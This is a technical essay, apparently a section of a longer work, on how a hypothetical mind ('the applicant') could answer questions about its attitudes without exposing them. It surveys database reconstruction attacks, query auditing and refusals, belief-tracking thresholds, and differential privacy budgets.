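The applicant might refuse to prove anything about individual attitudes and offer only rough totals. For example, it could prove that between 240 and 340 of a group of 500 attitudes are yes. Because the statement is true, its midpoint, 290, is within 50 of the exact total.

Dinur and Nissim (2003) studied answers like these in databases. Their database is a list of n bits. A question can be about any subset of the list, and the answer gives the number of ones in that subset with an error of at most E. Their theorems hold whether the error comes from noise or from a range that is true but vague, so they also apply to the applicant's proofs.

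Their first theorem supposes that a questioner asks for the total of every possible subset of n bits. If every answer is within αn of the truth, the questioner can recover all but at most 4αn of the bits. For example, if the bits represent 1,000 attitudes and every answer is within 50 of the truth (α = 0.05), the questioner gets at most 200 attitudes wrong.

The questioner simply picks any set of attitudes that fits all the answers. There is always at least one, because the true set fits. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain why any set that fits must be close to the truth:

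1. Suppose that the chosen set has more than 200 mistakes. Some are attitudes that it wrongly lists as yes, and the rest are attitudes that it wrongly lists as no. At least one of these two groups has more than 100 members.
2. The questioner asked about every subset, and so asked for the total of exactly that group.
3. The true total and the chosen set's total for that group differ by more than 100, because every attitude in it is wrong in the same direction.
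4. Both totals are within 50 of the answer, so they can differ by at most 100. This is a contradiction.

A questioner who asks about every subset doesn't need to know which one would expose a particular wrong set. But 1,000 attitudes have about 10³⁰¹ subsets, too many for anyone to ask about. Smaller groups are more exposed, since twenty attitudes have only about a million subsets. If the total for each subset were accurate to within 1, the questioner could reconstruct the twenty attitudes with at most four wrong.

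Answers with errors of up to 5% can keep some records hidden even after a very large number of questions. Cohen and colleagues consider a database that secretly picks a random half of its records and estimates every total from those alone. If the database is large, its estimates can stay within 5% of the truth for exponentially many questions. Yet nobody can reliably recover more than about 75% of the records, because half have no effect on the answers.

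The applicant could do the same with its attitudes and prove a true range around each estimate. It still wouldn't have much privacy, because the answers might expose every attitude in the chosen half, and there is an even chance that this half includes the one it most wanted to hide. Preventing reconstruction is therefore a weaker goal than protecting each secret.

### A thousand questions can be enough

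Dinur and Nissim's second theorem needs far fewer questions but more accurate answers. The attack has four steps:

1. For each question, toss a coin for every attitude to decide whether to include it.
2. Get a range for the total of each resulting subset.
3. Find 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 whose totals fall within all the ranges.
4. Round each number to 0 or 1.

Step 3 uses linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many linear constraints. It runs fast enough to be practical, and researchers have since used such attacks on real databases.

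Random questions work because a wrong set of attitudes can rarely match the true answers to all of them. If a set has 200 mistakes, half in each direction, a random subset of the attitudes includes about 100 of those mistakes. Most of them cancel out, but seldom exactly, so the wrong set's total for that subset typically misses the true total by about 7, half the square root of 200.

Suppose each proved range extends 2 on either side of its midpoint. Two totals in the same range can differ by at most 4, so about half of all random questions rule this set out. If the mistakes lean in one direction, the gap is usually larger and fewer questions are needed. About 2⁷¹⁷ sets have exactly 200 mistakes. Each question removes at least about half of those that remain, so roughly 700 questions should remove them all. There are more sets with 300 or 400 mistakes, but each question removes a larger share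 of them.

This calculation assumes an exhaustive search, which would take far too long. Linear programming avoids the search, though the proof that it works is more complicated. Cohen and colleagues state that the number of attitudes the attack gets wrong is at most a constant times E². The attack therefore recovers most of the attitudes if E is well below √n, which is about 32 when n is 1,000. The theorem doesn't apply to ranges as wide as plus or minus 50, but ranges of plus or minus 2 are narrow enough to be dangerous.

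A larger collection can safely give more accurate percentages. For a million attitudes, √n is 1,000, or 0.1% of the total, so answers accurate only to within 1% would be outside the range of this attack. For 1,000 attitudes, a 1% error is only 10, which is less than √n (about 32) and therefore within the attack's range.

Dwork and Yekhanin (2008), in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, say the original attack needs about n(log n)² questions. For 1,000 attitudes, that is nearly 100,000 questions, ignoring constants. They found a simpler attack that needs only n questions.

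Take four attitudes, A, B, C and D, each equal to 1 for yes or 0 for no. The questioner asks for the total of all four and the totals of A and B, A and C, and A and D. Then

(A + B) + (A + C) + (A + D) − (A + B + C + D) = 2A.

Similar sums give B, C and D. With 1,024 attitudes, the questioner numbers them in binary from 0 to 1,023. For each question, the questioner selects some of the ten digit positions and asks for the total over all attitudes whose numbers have an even count of ones in those positions. The positions can be selected in 1,024 ways, so there are 1,024 questions. To recover almost any attitude, the questioner adds some of the totals, subtracts the others and divides by 512. Because of the division, an error in any one answer has only a small effect on the result.

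Their proof implies that the questioner will get at most 36E² attitudes wrong when the ranges are plus or minus E. That is 36 out of 1,024 for ranges of plus or minus 1, but 900 for ranges of plus or minus 5, which is too many for the guarantee to be useful. This limit covers the worst case, in which all the errors work against the questioner. If the applicant placed each range at random around the true total, most of the errors would cancel, and the questioner could expect about 6 wrong attitudes with ranges of plus or minus 5 and about 95 with ranges of plus or minus 10. To protect itself better with ranges of the same width, the applicant would have to choose them deliberately, for example so that they also fit a false set of attitudes.

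None of the 1,024 questions depends on an earlier answer, so a hundred institutions could divide the list and ask ten or eleven each. None of them would learn much until they combined their answers. Dwork and Yekhanin describe such attacks as all-or-nothing, with the attacker learning nothing until the number of questions is comparable to n and then recovering a large share of the bits at once. An applicant that waited for signs that its attitudes were leaking would probably notice too late.

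### Vaguer answers and more natural questions

The applicant is unlikely to save itself by being especially vague now and then, because of a theorem that Dwork, McSherry and Talwar published in 2007. As *Subgraph Counting with Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) restates it, an attacker who asks a number of random questions proportional to n can recover 99% of the bits even if a fifth of the answers are arbitrarily bad, as long as the rest have errors below a small constant times √n. Cohen and colleagues add that an attacker with unlimited computing time needs only 51% of the answers to be accurate.

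A database can protect its data with false answers if no more than half of its answers have to be true. Dwork and Yekhanin mention one that answers half of the questions truthfully and the other half as if every bit were reversed. An attacker who doesn't know which half is which can't tell the real data from the reversed data. The applicant can't use this trick, because soundness prevents it from proving a false total.

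Ranges give even less protection if questioners can attach weights to the attitudes. Suppose a question gives attitude 417 a weight of 1,000 and nine other attitudes a weight of 1 each. The weighted total is then either below 10 or at least 1,000, so even a range of plus or minus 50 reveals attitude 417. Dwork and Yekhanin developed a more careful weighted attack that recovers any chosen bit. The number of questions it needs per bit does not depend on the database's size. It works even if nearly half of the answers are arbitrarily wrong, provided the errors in the rest are smaller than the largest weight.

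All of these attacks let the questioner choose subsets freely, and a list of 512 apparently random attitudes might arouse suspicion. Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and colleagues showed in *The Price of Privately Releasing Contingency Tables* that an attack can also work with ordinary statistical tables. Their tables count how many people in a database have each combination of a few characteristics, such as smokers over 60 with a particular disease. An attacker who knows everyone's other characteristics can use the tables to work out who has the disease.

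For the applicant, the characteristics would be public features of each attitude, such as whether it concerns lending or foreign clients. A regulator might ask how many of the attitudes concerning both are "yes". The proof treats the features as random and needs many more combinations than attitudes. Thirty features taken three at a time give 4,060 combinations. If all the totals have errors well below √n, an attacker can recover nearly all of the attitudes without naming any of them in a question.

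Real attitudes may also come in degrees. Filmus, Moran and Nesterova (2026), in *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries*, represent the secret as a point in d-dimensional space, with one dimension for each value. A question chooses a direction, and the answer gives the point's position along that direction to within δ. Every answer confines the point to a strip of width 2δ. After questions in every direction, no two points that fit all the answers can be more than 2δ apart. The questioner can then choose a central point and be wrong by at most

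√(2d/(d + 1))·δ,

which is about 1.41δ when d is large. More questions can't improve on this, because an adversary can always choose answers that fit every corner of a regular simplex, the d-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle, with sides of 2δ.

In high dimensions, though, the number of questions needed to get close to this limit grows exponentially with d. With far fewer questions, the worst-case error can be many times δ. Filmus and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to questions about distance, such as how far the applicant's values are from a published profile. *Reconstruction and Secrecy under Approximate Distance Queries* (2025) studies such questions in detail. Yes-or-no attitudes are easier to recover because rounding to 0 or 1 removes small errors, so a mind whose values were all matters of degree might be harder to rebuild exactly.

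### Questions that resist the attack

Some kinds of question make a mind hard to reconstruct from the answers. Suppose the applicant's attitudes are arranged by the amount of money at stake, and questioners can ask only how many are yes between two amounts. One mind's attitudes might alternate yes, no, yes, no along the list, and another's might alternate no, yes, no, yes. The two minds disagree about everything, but their totals between any two amounts differ by at most 1, so answers given as even slightly vague ranges can fit both.

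Mathematicians measure this effect with discrepancy. Each attitude is labelled +1, −1 or 0, with most labels nonzero, so that the labels come as close as possible to cancelling out in every permitted question. The discrepancy is the largest imbalance left in any question. When it is small, two very different sets of attitudes can give nearly the same answers to every permitted question. For random subsets, every such labelling leaves an imbalance of around √n in some question, which is why random subsets are so revealing.

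*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cautions that a set of published statistics may fit several databases, or even a large number. This applies well to the two alternating minds. It is less reassuring when the questions are about random subsets and the answers are accurate, because all the sets that fit are then close to the true one.

*Optimal Private Halfspace Counting via Discrepancy* (Muthukrishnan and Nikolov, 2012) uses discrepancy to work out how much error the answers to different questions must contain to protect privacy. For totals between two points on a line, earlier researchers had already found private methods whose errors grow only as a power of log n. Cohen and colleagues list histograms as another favourable case. A histogram sorts the attitudes into groups that don't overlap and gives one rough total per group, so there are no overlapping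 totals to compare.

These protections depend on the answers being approximate, since subtracting one exact total from another can still expose a single attitude. They also weaken as the questions become more flexible. Muthukrishnan and Nikolov treat items with d numerical features as points in d-dimensional space, and study questions that count the items on one side of a flat boundary. To protect privacy, answers about n items need an average squared error of around n^(1 − 1/d). For 1,000 attitudes with two features, such as the money at stake and the number of people affected, the typical error is about 6, ignoring constants. With ten features it is about 22, not far below the 32 needed for arbitrary subsets.

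## Refusing to answer

Besides restricting the kinds of question it accepts, the applicant could check each question as it arrives and refuse the dangerous ones. This is difficult because identifying them can take an impractical amount of computation, and a refusal can reveal as much as an answer.

### Keeping a log

Under the simplest policies, the applicant judges each question on its own. Suppose the applicant refuses to prove a total for any group of fewer than 100 attitudes. A questioner can still get attitude 417 by subtracting two totals, one for the last 500 attitudes and one for the same group with attitude 417 added. Database researchers call this kind of padding a tracker. The questioner can reuse the same 500 attitudes to get any other attitude in the first half of the list with one more question.

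Limiting how much questions can overlap stops this attack. David Dobkin, Anita Jones and Richard Lipton analysed such limits in *Secure Databases: Protection Against User Influence* (1979). Suppose every question must cover at least 100 attitudes and no two questions may share more than five. To isolate attitude 417 by adding and subtracting totals, the questioner needs one total that includes it and others to cancel the remaining 99 or more attitudes in that total. Each of the others can cancel at most five, so the attack takes at least 21 questions. But a list of 1,000 attitudes has room for at most 16 groups that obey both rules, so the applicant would be safe from this attack but could answer no more than 16 questions.

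Query auditing uses a log instead of fixed rules. The mind, or a program acting for it, records every question and answer. Before answering a new question, it checks whether the answer, combined with the log, would expose a protected value, and refuses if so. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, call this online auditing. Offline auditing checks whether a finished series of answers has already exposed a protected value.

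If the private values can be any numbers and the answers are totals, the check is routine algebra. The log can be written as a table with a row for each question and a column for each value. The log exposes a value if some combination of rows cancels all the other values.

Yes-or-no values are harder to audit. Shmatikov gives an example with four values:

x + y + w = 1
y + z = 1
x + z = 1

If w, x, y and z can be any numbers, many solutions fit. For instance, x and y could both be 0.2, with w = 0.6 and z = 0.8. But if each value must be 0 or 1, only one solution fits. The last two totals make x and y equal, and they can't both be 1, because the first total would then be at least 2. So x and y are 0, and w and z are 1. The algebraic check would have missed that these three totals expose all four values.

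Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved that auditing exact totals of yes-or-no values is coNP-complete. An auditor can show that attitude 417 is still hidden by finding two sets of attitudes that fit all the totals but differ on 417. To show that the totals expose it, the auditor must prove that no such pair exists, and no known method does this efficiently in every case. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) extended the result to other statistical questions. They identified the classes of questions that an auditor can check efficiently, and showed that all the rest are coNP-complete if a plausible conjecture about constraint problems holds.

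An applicant short of computing time could refuse any question it can't quickly show to be safe. Shmatikov describes one such test, from the work of Kleinberg and his co-authors. The applicant checks whether each attitude has a partner with the opposite value that appears in exactly the same questions. Swapping the two values would leave every total unchanged, so if every attitude has a partner, none can be deduced from the totals. The test will sometimes fail when the question is safe. It also uses the applicant's actual attitudes, so a refusal can depend on them.

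### When a refusal gives the answer

Suppose the strengths of five of the applicant's attitudes can each be any number. The applicant proves to the insurer that the strongest of the five has strength 10. The insurer then asks for the highest strength among the first four. If it is also 10, answering doesn't reveal any one attitude's strength, because any of the four could be the one at 10. If it is 7, answering would reveal that the fifth attitude has strength 10, so the applicant refuses. But the insurer knows that the applicant refuses only in that case, so the refusal also reveals the fifth attitude's strength.

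Shmatikov gives two more cases, which he credits to Kobbi Nissim. In one, three values add up to 15 and the auditor refuses to give the largest. It has a reason to refuse only if the largest is 5, which means all three are 5.

The other case involves values between 0 and 100, and an auditor that refuses to give any answer that would narrow one of them to a range of width 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two values, so anyone who knows the rule can infer that both are at most 1 or both are at least 99. It then reveals that the second and third values add up to 50. The second therefore can't be 99 or more, so the first two are at most 1 and the third is between 49 and 50. This answer exposed all three values because the auditor had left its own refusal out of the log.

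In *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2014) propose an auditor that works out everything each refusal leaks and takes it into account when checking later questions. This would have caught the sum of 50. But accounting for leaks afterwards isn't enough when the refusal alone reveals the value.

### Refusals that the questioner can predict

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a remedy that resembles the definition of zero knowledge. An auditor is simulatable if a program can work out whether it will refuse from the new question and the earlier questions and answers, without seeing the private data. Anyone who received the earlier answers could run this program, so they learn nothing from a refusal that they couldn't have worked out already.

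The auditor ignores the true answer and considers every answer consistent with the log. If any of them would expose a value, it refuses. In the insurer's case, the strongest of the first four could be 7 according to the log, and that answer would expose a value, so the auditor refuses even if the strongest is really 10.

Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that this works for maximum questions when the aim is to stop anyone from learning a value exactly. There are infinitely many possible answers, but what an answer exposes depends only on how it compares with the earlier ones. The auditor therefore needs to try only each earlier answer, one number in each gap between them, and one number beyond each end. If the insurer next asks for the strongest of the original five attitudes and a sixth, the auditor refuses, because any answer above 10 would have to be the strength of the sixth. If the question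 adds both a sixth and a seventh, the auditor can answer, because a number above 10 could belong to either.

The drawback is that the auditor refuses many harmless questions. If the five strengths all differ and every order is equally likely, the strongest is among the first four 80% of the time. In those cases, answering the insurer's question would have exposed nothing.

The problem is far worse with yes-or-no data. Shmatikov points out that a total of such data could always expose everything, because a group of 500 attitudes might contain 500 yeses. A simulatable auditor that tolerates no risk therefore refuses every request for a total, including the first.

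For sum questions, Kenthapadi and colleagues set a goal that allows some risk. They divide the range of each value into small intervals and require that the answers hardly change the probability that the value lies in any one of them. The auditor draws random data sets that fit the log, computes its answer for each, and refuses if too many of those answers would break the requirement. Its decision still depends only on the log, but a small chance remains that some answer in the series will break the requirement. An applicant with a similar tolerance could prove a total for 500 attitudes, because the chance that 500 coin tosses all agree is about 1 in 10¹⁵⁰.

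Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) concluded in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* that an auditor for sum questions could protect a large database with few refusals. But that is reassuring only if the auditor's goal is strict enough. An auditor that guards only against exact exposure would let the insurer become 99% sure of every attitude the applicant has.

### Tracking what the questioner believes

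*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Mardziel, Magill and colleagues, 2013) instead limits how confident the questioner can become. Its program models the questioner's beliefs about the secret as a probability distribution. For each new question, it works out how every possible answer would change that distribution. If any answer would push the probability of any possible value of the secret above a threshold, the program refuses to answer. Otherwise, it gives the exact answer and updates the distribution.

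Their main example is a man called Bob, who doesn't want advertisers to have more than a 20% chance of guessing his birthday. Days are numbered from 0 to 364, and the advertiser starts out thinking they are all equally likely. On day 260, the advertiser asks the program whether Bob's birthday falls within the next seven days, counting that day. A yes would leave seven possible days and a 14.3% chance of guessing correctly, while a no would leave 358 days and a much smaller chance. Both chances are under 20%, so the program answers, and the answer is no.

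The next day the advertiser asks the same question, which now covers days 261 to 267. The first answer already ruled out 261 to 266, so a yes would mean that the birthday is day 267. (A yes followed by a no would have revealed that it was day 260.) The program refuses, and it would refuse whatever the birthday was, so the advertiser learns nothing. Bob's birthday is day 270, so the true answer would have been a harmless no. The question is harmless for 357 of the 358 remaining days.

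A cap on the *average* chance of guessing the secret would have allowed the second question. That average is only 2 in 358 after the answer, or about 0.6%, because a yes, which would give the secret away, is so unlikely. Mardziel and colleagues argue that refusals are safe only if the cap applies to every possible answer, however improbable.

Approving questions one at a time, based on the answers already given, allows some questions that a plan made in advance would have to forbid. Suppose the advertiser waits until day 265 to ask again. Because the earlier answer was no, a yes would leave five days, 267 to 271, each with a chance of exactly 20%, which the threshold permits. Someone who had to approve both questions before either was answered would have to account for two yeses, which would leave only days 265 and 266, each with a 50% chance.

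The applicant could use such a threshold as a disclosure budget. Suppose nobody may have more than a 1% chance of guessing its reservation price, and 1,024 prices are equally likely at the start. The applicant can answer three questions that each halve the list of possible prices, which leaves 128 prices and a 0.8% chance of guessing the right one. Any further question that splits those 128 prices has some answer that leaves 64 or fewer, so the applicant must refuse it. If the members chose their three questions badly, they may never find out whether they can afford the applicant.

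The wording of a question matters too. If the regulator thinks the hidden loyalty is to one of ten banks, the applicant can't answer whether it is to the seventh, because a yes would identify the bank. With a threshold of 20%, the applicant could say whether the loyalty is to one of the first five.

Owners can set such thresholds separately for each secret and each questioner. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) gives database owners a command for this. In its example, a user called Mallory's belief that a patient has cancer must stay below 50%. The framework can also keep a belief *above* some level, which might appeal to an applicant worried about its reputation.

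### How much a program can track

Exact tracking becomes slow when there are many possible secrets, so Mardziel and colleagues group the possibilities into regions and keep upper and lower limits on the probabilities inside each. With these limits, the program may overestimate what the questioner knows but never underestimates it.

The timings are from a Mac Pro with two 2.26 GHz processors. For Bob's first question, the program found the exact probabilities in under a second using two regions with arbitrary flat sides, and in about 0.008 seconds using simple boxes. A program that listed the possibilities one by one took about 17 seconds. When the number of possible birth years grew from 37 to 101, the listing program had made little progress after a minute, while the region method was unaffected. Across all the test questions, boxes generally took tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and the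 more flexible shapes a few seconds to a few minutes.

The faster method sometimes fails. If the question is whether somebody is within a certain distance of a target, the answer links two coordinates in a way that a box can't represent. The program then has to assume that the questioner might know everything, so it refuses to answer. *ANOSY* (2022) also uses boxes, but draws them *inside* the set of secrets that an answer leaves possible, so if the box contains enough secrets, the true set does too.

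The tests by Mardziel and colleagues used at most four secret variables. That is enough for the applicant's price and loyalty, but a full distribution over its 1,000 attitudes would have to cover 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Questions written in their language also can't multiply one variable by another. Running the mind on an input would take many such multiplications, because a neural network repeatedly multiplies its private weights by values that depend on other private weights. Belief tracking is therefore practical today for a few simple facts about a mind, but probably not for arbitrary tests of its behaviour.

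### When the guess about the questioner is wrong

Belief tracking also depends on guessing correctly what the questioner believed at the start. Suppose the applicant's price is 700. Its three answers place the price between 640 and 767, and its program calculates that the members have a 0.8% chance of guessing it. But if the members have heard that the applicant only asks for multiples of 100, they know the price exactly, because 700 is the only one in that range.

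The applicant could allow for a range of beliefs and answer only if the threshold holds for all of them. Mardziel and colleagues suggest this, and the slides for a talk on the work, *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies*, give the example of assuming that no age is more than twice as likely as another. If the applicant assumed the same about its price, then after three halving questions some member might give one price a probability of 2 in 129, or 1.6%, so it could answer only two questions instead of three. This still wouldn't protect it against members who know about the round hundreds, because they consider some prices infinitely more likely than others.

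Kučera, Tsankov and colleagues note in *Synthesis of Probabilistic Privacy Enforcement* that no method can enforce a meaningful limit on a questioner's confidence for every belief the questioner might have started with. For example, a regulator might be convinced that the applicant either has an even price and is loyal to the seventh bank, or has an odd price and is not. Learning whether the price is even would then tell the regulator whether the applicant is loyal, even though the two seem unrelated. One can invent a belief like this for almost any question, so a mind that wanted to be safe against all such beliefs would have to say nothing.

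The applicant can usually rule out such strange beliefs. A well-informed questioner, such as an insurer that has studied hundreds of similar minds, is harder to rule out. Differential privacy, which adds noise to answers, does not require a model of the questioner's beliefs.

### Lying, refusing and being vague

A database can also protect a secret by lying. Researchers compare lies and refusals in work on controlled query evaluation, where a system checks each answer against a list of secrets before giving it.

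One clear advantage of lying is that the questioner may not notice the system is hiding anything. Suppose a database records the applicant's loyalty and its policy is to answer no to any question about a particular bank. It can answer all ten questions without revealing anything to someone who knows the policy, while a database that refuses has to refuse all ten.

But lies must stay consistent with earlier answers. If the database has already confirmed that the loyalty is to one of the ten banks, it has no safe reply left after nine noes, because a tenth would contradict that answer and expose the lying, and a yes would name a bank. To avoid this, it has to deny from the start that the loyalty is to any of them. A system that lies therefore has to account for combinations of secrets that nobody has asked about yet. A refusal is consistent with every state of the world, so it can't cause a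 contradiction later.

Soundness prevents a mind from lying in its proofs. It could still lie in ordinary conversation, but its questioners asked for proofs so that they wouldn't have to rely on its word.

A program can, however, give a vague answer instead of refusing. Kučera and colleagues developed a system that does this by merging some of the possible answers to a question. In their example, a researcher asks how many copies of a genetic variant Alice, Bob and their child Carol carry between them. Each has up to two copies, and Bob wants nobody to be more than 75% sure that he has two. A total of 6 would prove that he does, so a system like Mardziel's rejects the question, even though the actual total, 3, would leave the researcher only 25% sure. Kučera and colleagues' system merges 5 and 6 into one answer, after which the researcher can be at most 56% sure. It gives all other totals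 exactly.

Merging answers suits proofs well, because the mind can prove a true statement such as "the total is 5 or 6". The choice of which answers to merge doesn't depend on the secret, so it reveals nothing further. Finding the best choice can take a lot of computation, but Kučera and colleagues also give a faster method that finds a safe one. Merging doesn't help with a yes-or-no question, because merging the only two answers means giving neither.

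### Silence as an answer

Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the applicant is loyal to the seventh bank, and asks for a proof that it isn't. If every innocent applicant would supply the proof, a refusal raises the regulator's estimate from 10% to 100%. If only half would, a refusal raises it to 18%. The estimate stays at 10% only if innocent applicants refuse as often as guilty ones.

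Innocent applicants have a strong reason to give a proof, because it would clear them at once. Each applicant that does so makes the others' silence look worse. If a proof costs only a few cents, an applicant can't plausibly say that it was too expensive. Shmatikov's slides quote Oliver North and David Duncan, a former auditor of Enron, each declining on legal advice to answer questions. Nobody can stop an insurer from drawing a conclusion from silence, though a judge can tell a jury not to.

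Silence can also be informative when the mind didn't choose it. *Assuming You Knew* (2026) defines what an observer can infer from a program's visible output, including whether more output is coming. Because protecting that fact too can be burdensome and restrictive, the paper adopts a weaker standard that treats it as public at each step. For the applicant, a crash or a stalled proof could therefore reveal something if it happened only in certain states of mind.

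Simulatable refusal deals with suspicion as well as leakage if the applicant announces its rule before anyone asks a question. A regulator that has seen the whole log can then run the rule itself and confirm that it required a refusal, whatever the truth about the seventh bank. But the applicant must follow the rule even when a proof would clear its name. If it makes one exception because the truth is favourable, people will have good reason to take its next refusal as a sign that the truth is unfavourable.

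## Adding noise and keeping a privacy budget

An applicant that follows a strict refusal rule may answer only a handful of questions. With differential privacy it can answer far more, because it adds enough randomness to each answer that no single private fact has much influence on the result. A number, ε, limits that influence. The values of ε for successive answers add up, so the applicant can track how much it has revealed.

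### Neighbouring minds

Researchers developed the definition for databases, where two databases are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. The natural counterpart for minds is a pair that differ in one content, such as two versions of the applicant that disagree about attitude 417 and agree about everything else. Let M be the procedure that produces the answers, including its random choices. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring minds s and s′ and every set A of possible answers,

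Pr[M(s) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(s′) ∈ A].

If ε is 0.1, any answer is at most about 10.5% more likely from one neighbour than from the other. The probabilities come only from M's own coin tosses, so the limit holds regardless of what the questioner already knows or how much computing power it has.

An exact answer that depends on a private content has no finite ε. Suppose the applicant reports that 612 of its attitudes are yes. If attitude 417 were different, the total would be 611 or 613. The answer "612" therefore has probability 1 for one mind and 0 for its neighbour, and no multiple of 0 is as large as 1. Dwork points out in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that if an answer is impossible for one database, it must be impossible for its neighbours, then for their neighbours, and so for every database.

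This also rules out proving a rough total instead. A mind whose total is 341 cannot prove that its total lies between 240 and 340. No proof of a statement about the applicant's contents can have a finite ε if the statement would be false of some other mind. To use differential privacy in this strict form, the applicant has to prove that it computed a noisy answer correctly.

Vadhan (2017) explains in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* why the definition limits the ratio between probabilities rather than the difference. If it only required that the probability of any set of answers change by at most 0.001, the applicant could pick one of its 1,000 attitudes at random and publish it, which few people would call private. This would be allowed because each attitude has only a 0.001 chance of being picked.

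A common relaxation, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, allows a little of this by adding a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Vadhan interprets δ as an upper bound on the chance of a catastrophic failure. Publishing one random attitude satisfies the relaxed definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, so δ must be far smaller than one over the number of contents. The examples below set δ to one in a million.

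### Coins and noise

The oldest method is randomised response, which survey researchers have used since the 1960s to ask people embarrassing questions. In the version that Dwork describes, the respondent tosses a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they toss again and let the second coin choose the answer. A true yes comes out as yes three times in four, and a true no comes out as yes one time in four. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. For a general ε, the respondent gives the true answer with probability

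e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

The applicant could do this for each of its 1,000 attitudes and publish the results. Anyone could then estimate how many of the true answers are yes, because they know how often the coins change an answer. The estimate would typically be off by about 27.

Adding noise to the total works much better. One attitude can change the total by at most 1, so the noise only has to hide a difference of 1. The standard choice is Laplace noise, in which the density of an error z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|). Shifting this curve sideways by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, which is what the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.3 when ε is ln 3.

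At ε = 0.1 the standard deviation of the noise is about 14, and the error exceeds 30 only 5% of the time. If the true total is 612, the applicant will usually report a number between 582 and 642, which is accurate enough for many purposes. The noise stays the same size however many attitudes there are, so an error of 30 hardly matters for a mind with a million of them.

Some long questions use no more of the privacy budget than short ones. Suppose the regulator sorts the 1,000 attitudes into 20 subjects and asks for the total in each. Changing one attitude affects only one of the 20 totals, so the applicant can add the same amount of noise to each total and subtract 0.1 from the privacy budget for the whole list.

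If the question has no numerical answer, the applicant can use the exponential mechanism. For instance, to say which subject it is most cautious about, it would pick a subject at random with probability proportional to e^(ε·u), where u is the number of cautious attitudes about that subject. At ε = 0.1, a subject with 30 more cautious attitudes than another is about 20 times as likely to be picked.

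Questioners can do whatever they like with a noisy answer, including combining it with other data, without weakening the guarantee. So the published list of randomised attitudes could answer any number of later questions for a fixed 1.1 of the privacy budget. But questioners would have to accept the list's larger errors in every answer.

### How the costs add up

If the applicant draws fresh noise each time, a questioner can ask for the same total 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the standard deviation from 14 to 1.4. Dwork notes that repeating the first noisy answer doesn't solve the problem, because the questioner can word the same question differently, and in a rich enough language no program can always recognise that two questions are equivalent. The applicant therefore has to count every answer against the privacy budget.

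Under basic composition, it simply adds the charges. A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 cost at most 10 in total, even if the questioner chooses each question in light of the earlier answers. To see why, define the privacy loss of an answer y as

ln(Pr[M(s) = y]/Pr[M(s′) = y]).

A positive loss is evidence for s, and a negative one is evidence for s′. Each answer uses its own coins, so the probabilities multiply and the losses add. If every loss is between −0.1 and 0.1, a hundred of them sum to between −10 and 10.

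The total loss will almost never be near 10, though. Suppose all 100 questions are about attitude 417 and the applicant uses randomised response each time, so each answer is right 52.5% of the time. Some answers are evidence for yes and others for no, and most of them cancel. The total loss is about 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. It reaches 10 in favour of the truth only if all 100 answers are right, which happens about once in 10²⁸ attempts.

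Advanced composition takes advantage of this cancelling. For k answers that each cost ε, the total is

ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k·ln(1/δ)),

with a probability of at most δ that the loss is larger. For k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 1.05 and the second is 5.26, so the total is about 6.3. For fewer than 35 answers at these settings, plain addition gives the smaller figure.

These totals limit how far a questioner's beliefs can move. If the questioner is trying to tell which of two neighbouring minds gave the answers, the answers multiply the odds by at most e^ε, where ε is the total. Someone who starts with a 1% suspicion has odds of 1 to 99. A total of 1 can raise those odds to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of 2.7%. The table gives the highest belief that various totals allow, leaving aside the one-in-a-million failures.

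| Total ε | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 10.9% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 4.6 | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| 6.3 | 85% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A hundred answers at 0.1 each are therefore not very private in the worst case, even under the better formula. To keep the total privacy loss at 1, the applicant would have to reduce the loss per answer to about 0.018, which would give the noise in each total a standard deviation of about 77. A mind with 200 yeses could still be distinguished from one with 800. But if the attitudes are as random as coin tosses, the total varies by only about 16 from one mind to another, and the noise would hide the difference.

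### Keeping the account while people ask

The composition formulas assume that the number of answers and the privacy loss allowed for each are fixed in advance, but the applicant's questioners will not set these beforehand. An insurer may ask for a more accurate total because an earlier one looked odd, or stop because it has seen enough. In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) analyzed the case where the privacy losses and the number of answers also depend on earlier answers.

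Two tools track the privacy loss from a series of questions. A privacy filter has a fixed budget and checks each new question before anyone answers it. If the answer would take the total loss over the budget, the filter stops the series. A privacy odometer gives an upper bound on the loss so far after every answer, without a fixed budget.

Adding up the privacy losses is still valid for both filters and odometers. Putting the losses so far into the advanced formula is not, because a questioner can watch the evidence fluctuate and stop when it happens to be strong. Rogers and colleagues constructed a filter that matches the advanced formula except for worse constants. They also proved that an odometer must sometimes be less precise than a filter, because its bound has to hold whenever the questioner might stop.

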